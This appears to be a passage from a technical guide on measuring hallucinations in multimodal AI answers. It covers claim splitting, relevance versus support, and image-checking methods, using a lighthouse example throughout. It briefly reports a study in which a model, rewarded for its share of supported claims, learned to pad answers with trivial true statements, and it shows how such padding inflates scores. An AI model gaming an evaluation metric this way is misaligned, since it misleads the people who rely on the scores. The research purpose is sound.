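If the splitter drops a claim that contains an error, even a perfect judge will miss the error. Yang and colleagues compared claims written by GPT-4.1 with human reference claims for 300 samples, all with short texts. GPT-4.1 covered 96% of the human claims for images, 92% for video and 89% for audio, an average of 92%. It also repeated itself more for audio than for images.

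The figures for long reports are similar. In tests by Han and colleagues, models recovered 90.7% to 96.3% of the claims that human annotators had identified. GPT-5-mini recovered 90.7% while writing only 5.2 claims per paragraph, compared with 7.2 for the annotators. It probably packed several facts into some claims, which doesn't lower the share of claims recovered. GPT-5.2 wrote 7.9 claims per paragraph when it received ten sentences at a time, but 7.1 when it received 20.

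*EAVer* scores splitters on an F1 measure that penalises both missing and surplus claims. On human-annotated text answers, its own splitter scored 74.2 and the older FActScore procedure scored 31.0. The paper suggests that older methods produce too many very small or redundant claims. The test matches claims by similarity of wording, so FActScore's low score doesn't mean that most of its claims were false. The test may miss a correct claim that is worded differently, and it would easily match a claim that has "1984" in place of the original's "1974".

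Hand checks of text splitters have found few serious distortions. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 others that needed surrounding text to make sense. In *VetScore* (2026), a checker for long answers about animal health, researchers examined 120 pieces of text and found problems in 11. Five changed slightly in meaning, three were only partly split, two contained unresolved references, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting the splits changed the scores by an average of 0.07 for the affected pieces, but 0.006 across all 120.

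In a sample of 100 answers, Jing and colleagues found that their splitter had invented 2% of the facts it produced. The answers they studied averaged 11.3 facts, so that is about one invented fact in every four or five answers. An example in their prompt shows how this can happen. It derives "The woman is in a spot" from a caption about motorcyclists outside "a Polish gathering spot for women", although the caption doesn't mention any particular woman. If the judge rejects an invented claim, the splitter's error counts against the model. The risk is greater when one claim can decide the result, as in HallDetect, which flags the whole response if the evidence against any one claim outweighs the support for it.

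Some systems omit claims by design. HallDetect, for example, extracts at most ten from each response. The lighthouse reply just fits within that limit, but ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study averaged 34.7 facts, and a limit of ten would remove more than two-thirds of them. A practical safeguard is to record which sentence each claim came from, then read the sentences that produced none.

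### When splitting helps

When Yang and colleagues removed splitting, macro-F1 fell by 6.6 to 7.9 points, which is the clearest evidence for splitting in multimodal checks. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for errors and the F1 for sound claims, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For errors, precision is the share of flagged claims that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the checker flags. If 90 of 100 claims are sound, a checker that passes everything is 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 47 because it finds no errors.

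The loss was largest for image descriptions, where macro-F1 fell from 83.0 to 75.0. Removing the vote among several judges lowered scores by 4.5 to 5.3 points. Part of the drop from not splitting may occur because the test scores individual claims, and a single verdict cannot fit a response that mixes correct and incorrect ones. The test doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of splitting is their system's main bottleneck, because it removed splitting altogether instead of comparing better and worse splitters.

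FaithScore's results suggest that better splitting would help. The correlation between FaithScore and human ratings was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.20 for the best older measure. When it used facts that people had corrected, the correlation rose to 0.58. But the human ratings were also based on lists of facts. Annotators corrected ChatGPT's list and marked the wrong facts, and a fixed rule turned the share of wrong facts into a rating from 1 to 5. Agreement with readers' own impressions of the answers could be lower.

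Oukelmoun and colleagues compared HallDetect, which checks news summaries claim by claim, with a check of each summary as a whole. The whole-summary check caught 52% of the hallucinated summaries, and HallDetect caught 96% to 100%. HallDetect also raised more false alarms, since 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated, compared with 83% for the whole-summary check. HallDetect also compares each claim with source passages of several lengths, so these results don't show how much of the difference comes from splitting summaries into claims.

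Splitting can make results worse. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, divided 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. A model then judged each original rumour with the help of its parts. Splitting helped significantly only when each part came with its own human-selected evidence. When every part came with all the evidence instead, splitting did not improve accuracy and often reduced it. Wrong verdicts on the parts also affected the final verdict, though a judge that abstained when unsure did less damage than one that guessed wrong. The result doesn't transfer directly to claim-level checks, which usually report on the parts without recombining them, but it is still a good reason to give the judge the relevant photo or passage with each claim.

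Whole-answer checks may also work better for training. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded a text model only when a judge found no contradiction anywhere in its answer. They could process two to four times as many answers this way as by splitting each answer into claims. When they instead rewarded the share of supported claims, the model learned to write true statements that were trivial or irrelevant. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2, but only to 53.9 under the whole-answer reward.

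Chen and colleagues still split answers into claims to see what the training had changed. In biographies, the whole-answer reward reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

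## Separating unsupported detail from off-topic filler

A claim can be fully supported and still not help answer the question. Chen and colleagues' model, for example, learned to write trivial statements of this kind. A check therefore has to judge relevance separately from support.

In the lighthouse example, the user asked what the building is, how tall it is and when it was automated. The ten claims in the reply cover every combination of support and relevance.

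| | Relevant | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | 1, 2, 3: a lighthouse, named Kell Point, 31 metres tall | 4: a gull on the railing |
| **Unsupported** | 7, 8: who did the automation, what it cost | 9, 10: lighthouses warn ships, the age of the Pharos |
| **Contradicted** | 5: automation in 1974 | 6: three people on the gallery |

Claims 1 to 3 address the reader's question. The claim about the gull wastes a little of the reader's time and can't mislead anyone, but it makes the reply look better grounded than its useful part is.

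Claims 7 and 8 are riskier. They concern the automation, so the reader is likely to use them without knowing that only one is true. The remark about the Pharos is also unsupported, but a reader who only wants to know about Kell Point will probably skip it. Its main danger is that someone will mistake it for a fact from the supplied passage.

The wrong date does the most harm because it is the answer to part of the question. The miscount of people doesn't change any of the three answers, but it shows that the model misread the photo.

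The cells also need different fixes. A model that writes too much filler needs to write less, while a model that invents costs needs better evidence or more willingness to leave things out. A developer can't tell from a single score for both problems which one to work on.

### Instructions that merge the two

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *AnE*, describe a way of training multimodal models on reasoning problems. To estimate how much of the training data contained hallucinations, they had GPT-4o rate 1,000 examples from each of two sources on a 0–5 scale. A score of 1 covers "irrelevant detail" and very minor imprecision. Scores of 2 and 3 cover unsupported claims, and 3 also covers partial departure from the task. A score of 4 covers major fabrication or "substantially off-task content", and a 5 can mean the answer addresses a different task. Wang and colleagues counted every example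 scored 4 or 5 as hallucinated.

On this scale, a reply that accurately described the gull, the sky and the sea but left out the height and the date could score 4 and count as hallucinated. A reply that answered all three parts correctly and then invented the cost would probably score 2 and pass.

GPT-4o also gave each example one type label, with "task_drift" as an option, so anyone with the raw labels could separate out many of the off-task answers. But an answer that both drifts and fabricates gets only one label. The merged scale does little harm for Wang and colleagues' purpose, since off-task and fabricated answers both make bad training data, but it would mislead someone who read the resulting rate as a measure of fabrication.

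Instructions for human annotators can also mix errors with irrelevant content. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an automated examiner that questions a multimodal model about an image over several turns. They told annotators to mark any segment of the model's replies that was "wrong / conflicting / irrelevant regarding the image". The guide's four things to check (objects, attributes, relations and any text in the scene) don't cover relevance, so annotators had to decide for themselves what "irrelevant" meant.

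The wording also ties relevance to the image instead of the question. An annotator who took it literally would leave the gull unmarked, because it is in the photo, and mark the harbour authority, because it isn't. Both decisions are wrong if the goal is to find filler.

The word may have made little difference in practice. Li and colleagues classify 62% of the errors as hallucinated objects, 20% as wrong attributes, 15% as wrong relations and 3% as other errors, with no category for irrelevance. But the examiner's questions kept the models close to the image, and the same guide could give very different results on long answers that mix image description with background information.

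Another part of the same study handles relevance much better, because it marks relevance separately and still counts an irrelevant error as an error. Annotators read a user's situation and goal, then ticked each question and each already marked error that related to the goal. As a rule of thumb, they considered whether a person trying to achieve the goal "would care whether it is correct". Using 100 question-answer pairs, Li and colleagues found that captions and yes-or-no questions exposed errors peripheral to the user's goal more often than their own examiner did.

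### Scoring relevance apart

*Ragas* (Es et al., 2023) introduced a set of measures for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. Its "faithfulness" score is the same as support precision. Its "answer relevance" score, by design, does not measure whether the answer is true.

To compute answer relevance, a language model reads the answer without the user's question and guesses several questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then turns each guess, and the real question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity between the guesses and the real question:

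answer relevance = (1/*n*) × [sim(*q*, *q*₁) + … + sim(*q*, *q*ₙ)]

Here *q* is the real question, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the guesses, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

The measure scores relevance separately from truth. Suppose a user asks only when Kell Point was automated. The answer "Kell Point was automated in 1974" gives the wrong date, but the question generated from it is almost identical to the user's, so the error doesn't lower the score. A true answer about the Pharos scores lower because the question generated from it is about the ancient world.

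The answer relevance score is much less useful for finding filler in a long answer. It gives one number for the whole text, and as Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ragR*, a recent reimplementation, a low score can mean an off-topic, vague or incomplete answer. The original validation doesn't settle how well the score detects padding either, because it didn't test answers with extra material added on purpose. Instead, Es and colleagues compared ordinary answers to 50 questions with deliberately incomplete ones. Their measure agreed with people about which answer was more relevant in 78% of cases, while two ways of asking ChatGPT directly reached 52% and 40%.

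*ARES* (2023) also trains separate judges for answer faithfulness and answer relevance. Its accuracy on answer relevance was, on average, 14.4 percentage points higher than that of Ragas.

Relevance scores are a poor substitute for checking support. Martin and colleagues used the Ragas relevance measure to rank systems that write articles from videos, then compared that ranking with one based on people's claim-by-claim checks against the videos. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −26.7. An automatic estimate of support precision, checked against the same videos, had a tau of 73.3 with the human ranking. These figures come from the same small test as the quality ratings, so the exact values mean little. Martin and colleagues still recommend measuring answer relevance alongside support.

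Relevance and faithfulness scores can also influence each other, even when they are reported separately. The team that won the 2025 LiveRAG contest (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025, *SIGIR 2025*) had a judge model score the two in separate requests during its own testing, to keep one score from affecting the other (Ran, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge*).

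| Score | Relevance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct answer, nothing irrelevant | – |
| 1 | Useful answer, perhaps with harmless irrelevant content | Every part has support |
| 0 | No answer, such as "I don't know" | Some parts lack support |
| −1 | Does not answer the question | No part has support |

The relevance scale includes correctness. Under the contest rules, as Ran and colleagues describe them, a wrong date for Kell Point and an essay on the Pharos both get −1. The faithfulness prompt also instructs the judge to consider whether the response correctly answers the question.

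Ran and colleagues scored relevance and faithfulness separately, which let them see a choice that a single score would have hidden. They compared two versions of their system on 100 questions. The new version was more relevant on 8 questions and less relevant on 7, but it was more faithful on 12 and less faithful on 14. They prioritized relevance and submitted the new version. The differences are small enough to be noise, but a team that cared more about faithfulness could reasonably have kept the old one.

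Some evaluations compute the two scores separately and then merge them. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026), for example, uses Ragas to measure faithfulness and answer relevance, then combines them into an "Answer Quality Score". This is harmless if the results also report the two original scores.

### Helpfulness and truthfulness in PROVE

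*Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam et al., ICCV 2025) presents PROVE, a test that gives each answer about an image two scores. The paper opens with a case where an ordinary judge fails. Asked how many puppies are in a photo, a model replies, "There are four labradoodle puppies." The judge has only a short caption that mentions four puppies on a light blue rug. It gives the reply 1 out of 5 because the caption doesn't specify the breed, although the breed is right.

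PROVE starts with better evidence, using 5,000 photos with human-written captions that average 136 words. A language model breaks each caption into entities (a puppy), attributes (there are four puppies) and relations (one thing stands on another). These form a scene graph, a network whose points are things and whose links are relations. The average graph contains about 41 such facts.

GPT-4o then writes 10 to 15 question-answer pairs for each image, and a short program for each pair that looks up the answer in the graph. Prabhu and colleagues drop a pair if the program fails or returns a different answer. They also remove questions that are trivial, ambiguous or duplicated, which leaves about 10,600 pairs. In a sample of 170, people judged 95.9% of the questions relevant and 98.2% of the answers correct.

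To score a reply, another language model breaks both the reply and the correct answer into facts of the same kinds. The procedure first deletes from the correct answer any fact that the question already contains, so a reply earns nothing for repeating the question. The two scores are then:

- helpfulness = facts from the shortened correct answer that appear in the reply / all facts in the shortened correct answer
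- truthfulness = facts in the reply that match the caption or the image / all facts in the reply

Two facts match if the similarity of their embeddings is above 0.75. Even a long caption omits details, so a separate vision model also checks each fact against the image.

In the puppy example, the question already mentions puppies, so the shortened correct answer contains only the number four. The reply gives that number, so it scores 100% for helpfulness. It also scores 100% for truthfulness, because the long caption includes the puppies, their number and their breed.

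Helpfulness here is a kind of coverage and truthfulness is a kind of support precision, so neither measures relevance. Mentioning the breed doesn't lower the reply's scores, which is fair, but ten accurate remarks about the rug wouldn't lower them either. If the reply also contained an error, those remarks would raise its truthfulness score.

Prabhu and colleagues tested twelve models, including these four:

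| Model | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.89 | 85.74 |
| InternVL2 (26B) | 54.64 | 82.24 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 50.50 | 87.33 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | 45.70 | 82.79 |

The helpfulness and truthfulness scores were nearly independent across the twelve models, with a correlation of 0.1, so progress on one is little evidence of progress on the other. The paper describes the results as a trade-off in which more helpful models often hallucinate more, but this is too strong, because a general trade-off would make the correlation negative. GPT-4o was the most helpful model and still had above-average truthfulness, while the small Qwen model did badly on both.

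Comparing particular models gives better evidence of a trade-off between helpfulness and truthfulness. On questions that call for a description, GPT-4o was 7.85 points more helpful than LLaVA-1.5 but 2.61 points less truthful. On narrower questions, such as what colour a bicycle is, it was still 7.13 points more helpful, and the gap in truthfulness shrank to about one point. Describing more seems to give a model more chances to be wrong. All twelve models are now old, so their ranking no longer matters much.

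The helpfulness score had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, but the truthfulness score reached only 0.57 and was too high by 11% on average, mainly because of the comparison with the image. In one published example, GPT-4o read a pocket watch showing 8:30 as 10:10 and LLaVA-1.5 read it as 12:00, yet both answers scored about 74 for helpfulness, probably because sentences that give different times have similar embeddings.

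### Judging relevance claim by claim

None of these methods labels individual claims as relevant or off-topic. A person or a judge model can label them using a list and a deletion test.

Before reading the answer, the checker lists what the user asked for. For Kell Point, the list is the building's identity, its height and the date it was automated. The checker then considers, for each claim in the answer, whether the user would be worse off without it.

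The test works only if the grader assumes that the claim is true. Otherwise every false claim looks off-topic, because deleting an error always improves an answer. The wrong date for Kell Point is relevant because a correct date in its place would matter. The grader also has to remove duplicates before applying the test, since deleting one of two copies never makes an answer worse. Judging relevance without seeing the verdicts on support also helps, for the same reason that Ran and colleagues used separate requests.

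The gull, the people on the gallery, the purpose of lighthouses and the Pharos all fail the test. Claims 7 and 8 are harder to classify because the user asked when the automation took place, not who did it or what it cost. A strict reader would call both claims filler. The grid lists them as relevant because they add detail about an event the user asked about, and many users would want it. Either rule works if the instructions state it and annotators apply it to every answer.

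Other borderline cases depend on who is asking and why:

| Claim | Situation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "An automated lighthouse needs no resident keeper." | The user asked for the date of automation. | Relevant |
| "Lighthouses warn ships." | The user asked for the date of automation. | Off-topic |
| "Part of the gallery railing is missing." | The user asked for the height and plans to climb up tomorrow. | Relevant |
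| "Rocky coasts can be dangerous." | The user asked for the height and plans to climb up tomorrow. | Off-topic |
| "The building is a lighthouse, not a windmill." | The user asked how tall "this windmill" is. | Relevant |

Background is relevant when the user needs it to understand the answer. Many people don't know what automation means for a lighthouse, but someone who asks about it almost certainly knows what lighthouses are for. For a young child, though, "Lighthouses warn ships" might be the most useful sentence in the reply.

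A safety warning can be relevant even if the user didn't ask for it. For example, a warning about a missing railing in the user's photo affects what they are about to do, while a remark about rocky coasts would fit almost any photo of the sea. If scoring ignored this difference, a model could add a stock warning to every answer and have it count as relevant.

The list of requests isn't enough to judge relevance, because an answer may also need to correct the user's mistake. The user with the "windmill" asked only for a height, but an answer that gave the height without correcting the mistake would be worse. Li and colleagues deliberately included questions with false premises. One asked for the colour of a cat on a desk where there was no cat, and LLaVA-1.5 replied that the cat was black. The only relevant reply is that there is no cat, even though it doesn't name a colour.

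### How padding moves the score

The lighthouse reply has a support precision of 4 out of 10. If the model adds ten trivial claims that the photo supports, such as "The sky is blue" and "The tower has a door", the score rises to 14 out of 20. If it instead adds ten true claims that neither the photo nor the passage covers, such as "Paris is in France", the score falls to 4 out of 20.

| Version of the reply | Supported | Contradicted | Unsupported | Support precision | Share contradicted |
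|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% | 20% |
| Plus ten trivial claims that the photo supports | 14 | 2 | 4 | 70% | 10% |
| Plus ten true claims without support | 4 | 2 | 14 | 20% | 10% |

The three replies give the user the same answers and the same wrong date. Adding *k* supported claims to a reply changes its score from *s*/*n* to (*s* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*), and adding *k* unsupported ones changes it to *s*/(*n* + *k*). Fifty trivial but supported observations about the photo would bring the lighthouse reply to 90%. In these replies, both kinds of padding also halve the share of contradicted claims, so even the reply with the worst support precision would look like an improvement if only contradictions were tracked. A score restricted to the six relevant claims would be the same for all three replies, though filtering changes what the score measures (see the discussion of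 scoring).

Li and colleagues' data suggest that length affects real measurements in a similar way. They compared CHAIR, the older test for invented objects, with the number of hallucinations that people found in each model's replies. For LLaVA-1.5, the correlation was 0.04 when CHAIR was expressed as a share of all the objects mentioned, and 0.32 when it was a plain count. The count also did better for the other three models, though its correlation stayed close to zero or negative. Part of the gain is automatic, because people's results were counts too, and longer replies tend to raise both.

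### Errors in off-topic claims

It is easy to justify setting aside filler like the remarks about the gull or the Pharos, but harder when the off-topic claim is false, like the claim that three people stand on the gallery.

The case for ignoring errors in off-topic details is that the score should show how well the model answered the question. A wrong visitor count doesn't matter to a user who wants a height and a date. If the reply also gets the date wrong, counting the two errors equally makes it look twice as bad as it is for that user. It also penalises models that describe more. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the description of the alphabet mural failed because of this kind of error.

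There are good reasons to keep counting errors that are off-topic. Suppose an answer miscounts the people in a photo when the question was about something else. Readers don't know which sentences a checker has set aside, and someone may later use that count. The miscount is also evidence about how well the model reads photos. And relevance is partly a matter of opinion, so if off-topic errors are excused, a lenient judge can remove an error by calling it off-topic.

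The main score can leave out off-topic claims that are supported or unsupported, because their number mostly reflects how much the model wrote. The results should always include contradicted claims, each labeled for relevance. For the lighthouse reply, the checker would report two contradictions, one about the date the user asked for and one about people the user never mentioned.

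## Checking a claim against an image

Listing contradictions separately is useful only if the judge has read the picture correctly. If an answer says there are three people on the gallery when there are only two, a judge that mistakes a shadow for the third person will mark the false claim as supported.

A checker can test a claim against an image in four main ways, and many systems combine two or more.

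| Method | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a multimodal model directly | Actions, scenes, general appearance | It may accept any plausible claim |
| Send questions to tools | Written text, clearly visible objects, outside facts | A tool's mistake can become the verdict |
| Locate the described thing in the pixels | Objects and their visible properties | It cannot point to an absence |
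| Poll several models | Claims that one model often gets wrong | Models share many mistakes |

### Supported, contradicted or left open

The basic task is called visual entailment. Given an image and a sentence, the judge chooses one of three labels: entailment if the image shows that the sentence is true, contradiction if it shows that the sentence is false, and neutral if it shows neither. These labels correspond to supported, contradicted and unsupported claims. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) defines the task in logical terms. If *F* is the set of facts the evidence establishes, a claim *c* is supported when *c* follows from *F*, contradicted when not-*c* follows from *F*, and unknown when neither does.

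Many image checkers, including OmniHallu (Yang et al., 2026), use only two labels, so they don't distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. They would give the miscount on the gallery the same label as the claim about the harbour authority's role, although only the miscount shows that the model misread the photo.

When a judge must choose between "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient", the hardest claims are those about something the evidence doesn't show. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedic claims against text, instructs its judge to answer "insufficient", never "refuted", when the text doesn't mention something. That rule is wrong for photos, because a photo that clearly shows a whole gallery can refute a claim that there is a dog in it.

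Checkers that first turn the picture into a caption can mislabel contradicted claims as neutral, because a caption of a frame without a car doesn't mention that there is no car. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested a checker in which one model described a video frame without seeing the claim, and another compared the description with the claim. The checker caught 11 invented claims, or 79% of the total, because neutral counted as a failure. But it labelled seven of them neutral and only four contradicted, so its split between intrinsic and extrinsic errors would have been badly wrong.

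The same confusion affects SNLI-VE, a widely used dataset for visual entailment. Its creators took sentences that already had labels based on photo captions, then replaced the captions with the photos. A caption may not specify whether a man is wearing a hat, but the photo usually shows it. *e-ViL* (2021) found that 38.6% of the neutral labels in a sample of 535 were wrong, and *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) found 30.6% in a sample of 150.

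Forcing a yes or no answer leaves no way to record that an image doesn't settle a claim. *Genesis* (2026), which builds examples of visual reasoning, tells its verifier to answer "no" if it can't evaluate a question's premise. This is a reasonable way to discard doubtful pictures, but in a claim check it would record every "can't tell" as "absent".

The best rule is to ask what area the claim covers and whether the image shows all of it clearly enough for the object to be visible. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* points out that an unseen object may still be present if the claim extends beyond the view.

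| Claim | What the photo shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A dog lies on the gallery. | The whole gallery, with no dog | Contradicted |
| There is no dog on the gallery. | The whole gallery, with no dog | Supported |
| A dog lies behind the tower. | Only the front of the tower | Unsupported |
| One visitor is wearing a ring. | Hands too small to make out | Unsupported |
| Four people are at the lighthouse. | Two people outside, but not the interior | Unsupported |

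### Asking a model directly

The simplest judge is a multimodal model that receives the image and a claim and decides whether the claim is true. A checker can also skip the judge and use signals from the model that wrote the answer, such as the probability it assigned to each word.

In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Lee, Yoon and colleagues showed why such signals fail on long descriptions. They asked the model LLaVA-NeXT for very detailed descriptions of photos, had people mark the objects it had invented, and compared four ways of finding those objects automatically. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance, in percent, that it ranks an invented object as more suspicious than a real one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

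| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence: the probability the model gave the object's name while writing | 57.5 |
| A separate object detector | 61.5 |
| Consistency: how often the object appears in 40 new descriptions | 73.5 |
| Isolation: asking LLaVA-NeXT whether the object is in the photo | 81.4 |

The confidence and consistency methods could not detect invented objects after the 192nd token (a token is a word or part of a word). Lee and colleagues think this is because a model relies more on its own earlier text, and less on the image, as its description grows. After describing a kitchen with a stove, it may confidently add a kettle that isn't there, and may do so in most of the 40 new versions too. Asking about the kettle separately removes the influence of the earlier text, which is a good reason to check claims outside the answer. But at a setting that catches 95% of the invented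 objects, isolation would also flag 71.7% of the real ones.

Direct judges can also strongly favour one verdict. *Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 3,000 descriptions of objects in photos. The descriptions were written by 18 models and averaged 16.4 words, and people had labelled whether each one contained a hallucination.

| Judge | Hallucinated descriptions caught | Sound descriptions accepted | Accuracy |
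|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 31.4% | 93.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o, with an explanation | 53.8% | 81.6% | 68.3% |
| FaithScore | 75.3% | 44.6% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B), verdict only | 83.2% | 16.5% | 48.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B), verdict only | 98.8% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

LLaVA-OneVision rejected almost everything, so its high catch rate doesn't show that it can tell false claims from true ones. GPT-4o accepted too many claims and missed more than two-thirds of the errors until it had to explain its verdicts. These models are now old, but a new judge's misses and false alarms still need to be measured separately before it can be trusted to accept or reject claims.

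Some verdicts hardly depend on the picture. Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025), in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, replaced every photo in a test with a black image. The only sensible verdict was neutral, but Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) answered "entailment" 84% of the time with one prompt and 90% with another. Given the sentence "2 basketball players", its explanation described two people in basketball jerseys. With the real photos, changing the order of the labels in the prompt raised the share of entailment verdicts from 57% to 83%.

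More recent models still answer questions about images they haven't received. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three of four models never declined to answer when the image was missing. The fourth, Gemma 4, declined 293 of 300 questions about spatial layout but only 21 of 700 about counting. Anyone running a claim check can test for this by sending the judge a sample of claims with a blank image. If the judge marks a claim about visible content "supported", it has accepted that claim without evidence.

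### Turning the claim into questions for tools

UniHD, the 2024 checker from Chen and colleagues, tried to make the judge less dependent on its own impression of the picture. It works in four stages:

1. A multimodal model, either GPT-4V or Gemini, splits the answer into claims.
2. The same model writes questions for each claim, or "none" where a tool isn't needed. For a claim about an athlete's uniform, it asks what colour the uniform is and lists "athlete" and "uniform" as objects to find.
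3. The tools run in parallel. An object detector, Grounding DINO, returns the position of each athlete and uniform. A text reader, MAERec, transcribes any writing in the scene, and a Google search looks up outside facts. No special tool exists for attributes such as colour, so the multimodal model answers those questions itself.
4. The model receives the image, the claims and all the tool results, then labels each claim "hallucinatory" or "non-hallucinatory" and gives a reason.

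For the lighthouse, the detector could return two boxes marked "person", and the text reader could return "Kell Point". A human reviewer can easily check both results.

With GPT-4V, UniHD reached a claim-level macro-F1 of 81.63 on answers about images. Without tools, the same model reached 79.08 with two worked examples in its prompt and 74.97 with none, so the examples helped more than the tools did. The tools helped most with written text and outside facts. They helped little with attributes, where the "tool" was the judge model looking at the image again.

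Chen and colleagues also describe two kinds of failure. In one, a tool returned wrong evidence and the judge relied on it. In the other, the evidence was right but GPT-4V did not change its initial verdict. Storing the tool results with each verdict makes it possible to tell whether the tool or the judge caused an error.

With web search, UniHD can pass a claim that the photo doesn't support, which changes what the check measures. A check of grounding should record the search result separately from the verdict.

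### Locating the described thing

A detector such as Grounding DINO is good at finding "person" but has more trouble with "the bearded man in a red coat who is leaning on the railing". VBackChecker, which Guo and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, checks descriptions like this without splitting them. If it finds a match in the image, it marks the exact pixels. Otherwise, it rejects the description and explains the conflict in words.

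It is hard to teach such a model to reject near matches. When asked for a person in white, an older model of this type picked out someone in black standing near a white wall. Guo and colleagues trained theirs on 300,000 accurate descriptions and 500,000 that another model had altered by adding errors such as invented objects and wrong colours. Without this training data, its accuracy on their test was 50.4%, about the same as guessing.

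With it, VBackChecker caught 64.1% of the hallucinated descriptions and accepted 60.9% of the sound ones, an overall accuracy of 62.5%. These rates are more balanced than those of the direct judges in the table, but the paper's claim that VBackChecker rivals GPT-4o is generous, since GPT-4o with explanations was almost six points more accurate. Its accuracy also fell from 67.3% on descriptions of one to five words to 59.1% on those of 51 to 110 words. VBackChecker is wrong more than a third of the time, so it shouldn't decide verdicts alone. Its outlines are still valuable because a person can quickly see whether the model has marked the right thing.

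Locating what a claim describes works for things that occupy a definite place in the picture, but not for a claim like "there is no dog on the gallery", which is true because there is nothing to outline. It also can't separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones. VBackChecker has only two outcomes, so when it fails to find "the ring on the visitor's finger", the finger could be bare or the hand could be out of view.

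### Polling several models

For images, OmniHallu uses an object detector, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, to check claims that an object exists. Three multimodal models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B and GPT-4.1) independently judge claims about attributes, relations and events, and their judgments are combined by majority vote. A reasoning model, GPT-5.2, then uses the vote and each judge's evidence to assign the label and give a reason for it.

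OmniHallu's macro-F1 on image descriptions rose from 77.62 with one expert to 80.54 with two and 82.95 with three. UniHD, running on GPT-4.1, scored 78.88 on the same test, but the comparison favors OmniHallu because its final model was newer. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the final model, OmniHallu scored 78.44, slightly below UniHD, so the stronger final model explains all of OmniHallu's lead on images.

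The cost figures below are averages per sample, meaning one short response with all its claims.

| Method | Model calls | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 checking alone | 1 | About 3 seconds | $0.02 |
| UniHD | 4–6 | About 12 seconds | $0.08 |
| OmniHallu, full system | 5–8 | About 15 seconds | $0.12 |
| OmniHallu with a small verifier first | 1.7–2.8 | About 6 seconds | $0.05 |

GPT-4.1 on its own scored 76.91 on images, two points below UniHD, at a quarter of the price. It may be the better choice for a large, low-stakes check.

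The small verifier in the last row is a 7-billion-parameter model that outputs "supported", "unsupported" or "abstain". It checks each claim before the detector and the panel do. If its confidence is above 0.85, its verdict stands, and if it abstains, the full system takes over. On held-out samples, this arrangement sent 34.2% of cases to the full system and reached a macro-F1 of 80.52, compared with 78.94 for the verifier alone.

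Yang and colleagues trained the verifier with rewards for matching the human labels, agreeing with the panel, and avoiding overconfidence where the panel's signals conflicted. The score fell most, to 71.55, when they removed the reward for agreeing with the panel, compared with 74.21 when they removed the reward for matching the human labels. The verifier has therefore probably learned some of the panel's mistakes too.

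Across images, video and audio, claims about objects were the easiest to check, followed by attributes, events and relations. For example, confirming that the photo contains a gull is easier than confirming that the gull is sitting on the railing rather than flying behind it. Polling and reasoning helped most with relations, where OmniHallu improved on earlier methods by 9.2 points on average.

OmniHallu's results may overstate its performance on the answers that most need checking. Its image samples are short, averaging only 4.2 claims. Yang and colleagues also removed the roughly 24.3% of initial samples on which the three annotators did not all agree. The three models on the panel also wrote many of the image descriptions in the test, and a model that misread a photo while describing it may well misread it again while judging.

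Even on this test, OmniHallu missed 18.7% of the hallucinated claims about images and wrongly flagged 17.3% of the sound ones. About 39% of the responses about images, video and audio contained hallucinations. If only ten of an answer's 100 claims were wrong, the same miss and false-alarm rates would produce about eight correct flags and 16 false ones, so a person would still need to review the flags.

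### Combining verdicts

A majority vote treats every judge as equally reliable. Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, looked for a better way to combine verdicts on whole sentences. One of their methods splits a sentence into facts, labels each fact separately as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and applies a rule:

- The sentence is contradicted if the image contradicts at least one fact.
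- It is supported if the image supports every fact.
- Otherwise, it is neutral.

If a photo showed two girls handing out leaflets but cut off whatever was in their other hands, it would support the part about literature in the sentence "Two girls are handing out literature and balloons." The part about balloons would be neutral, and so would the whole sentence.

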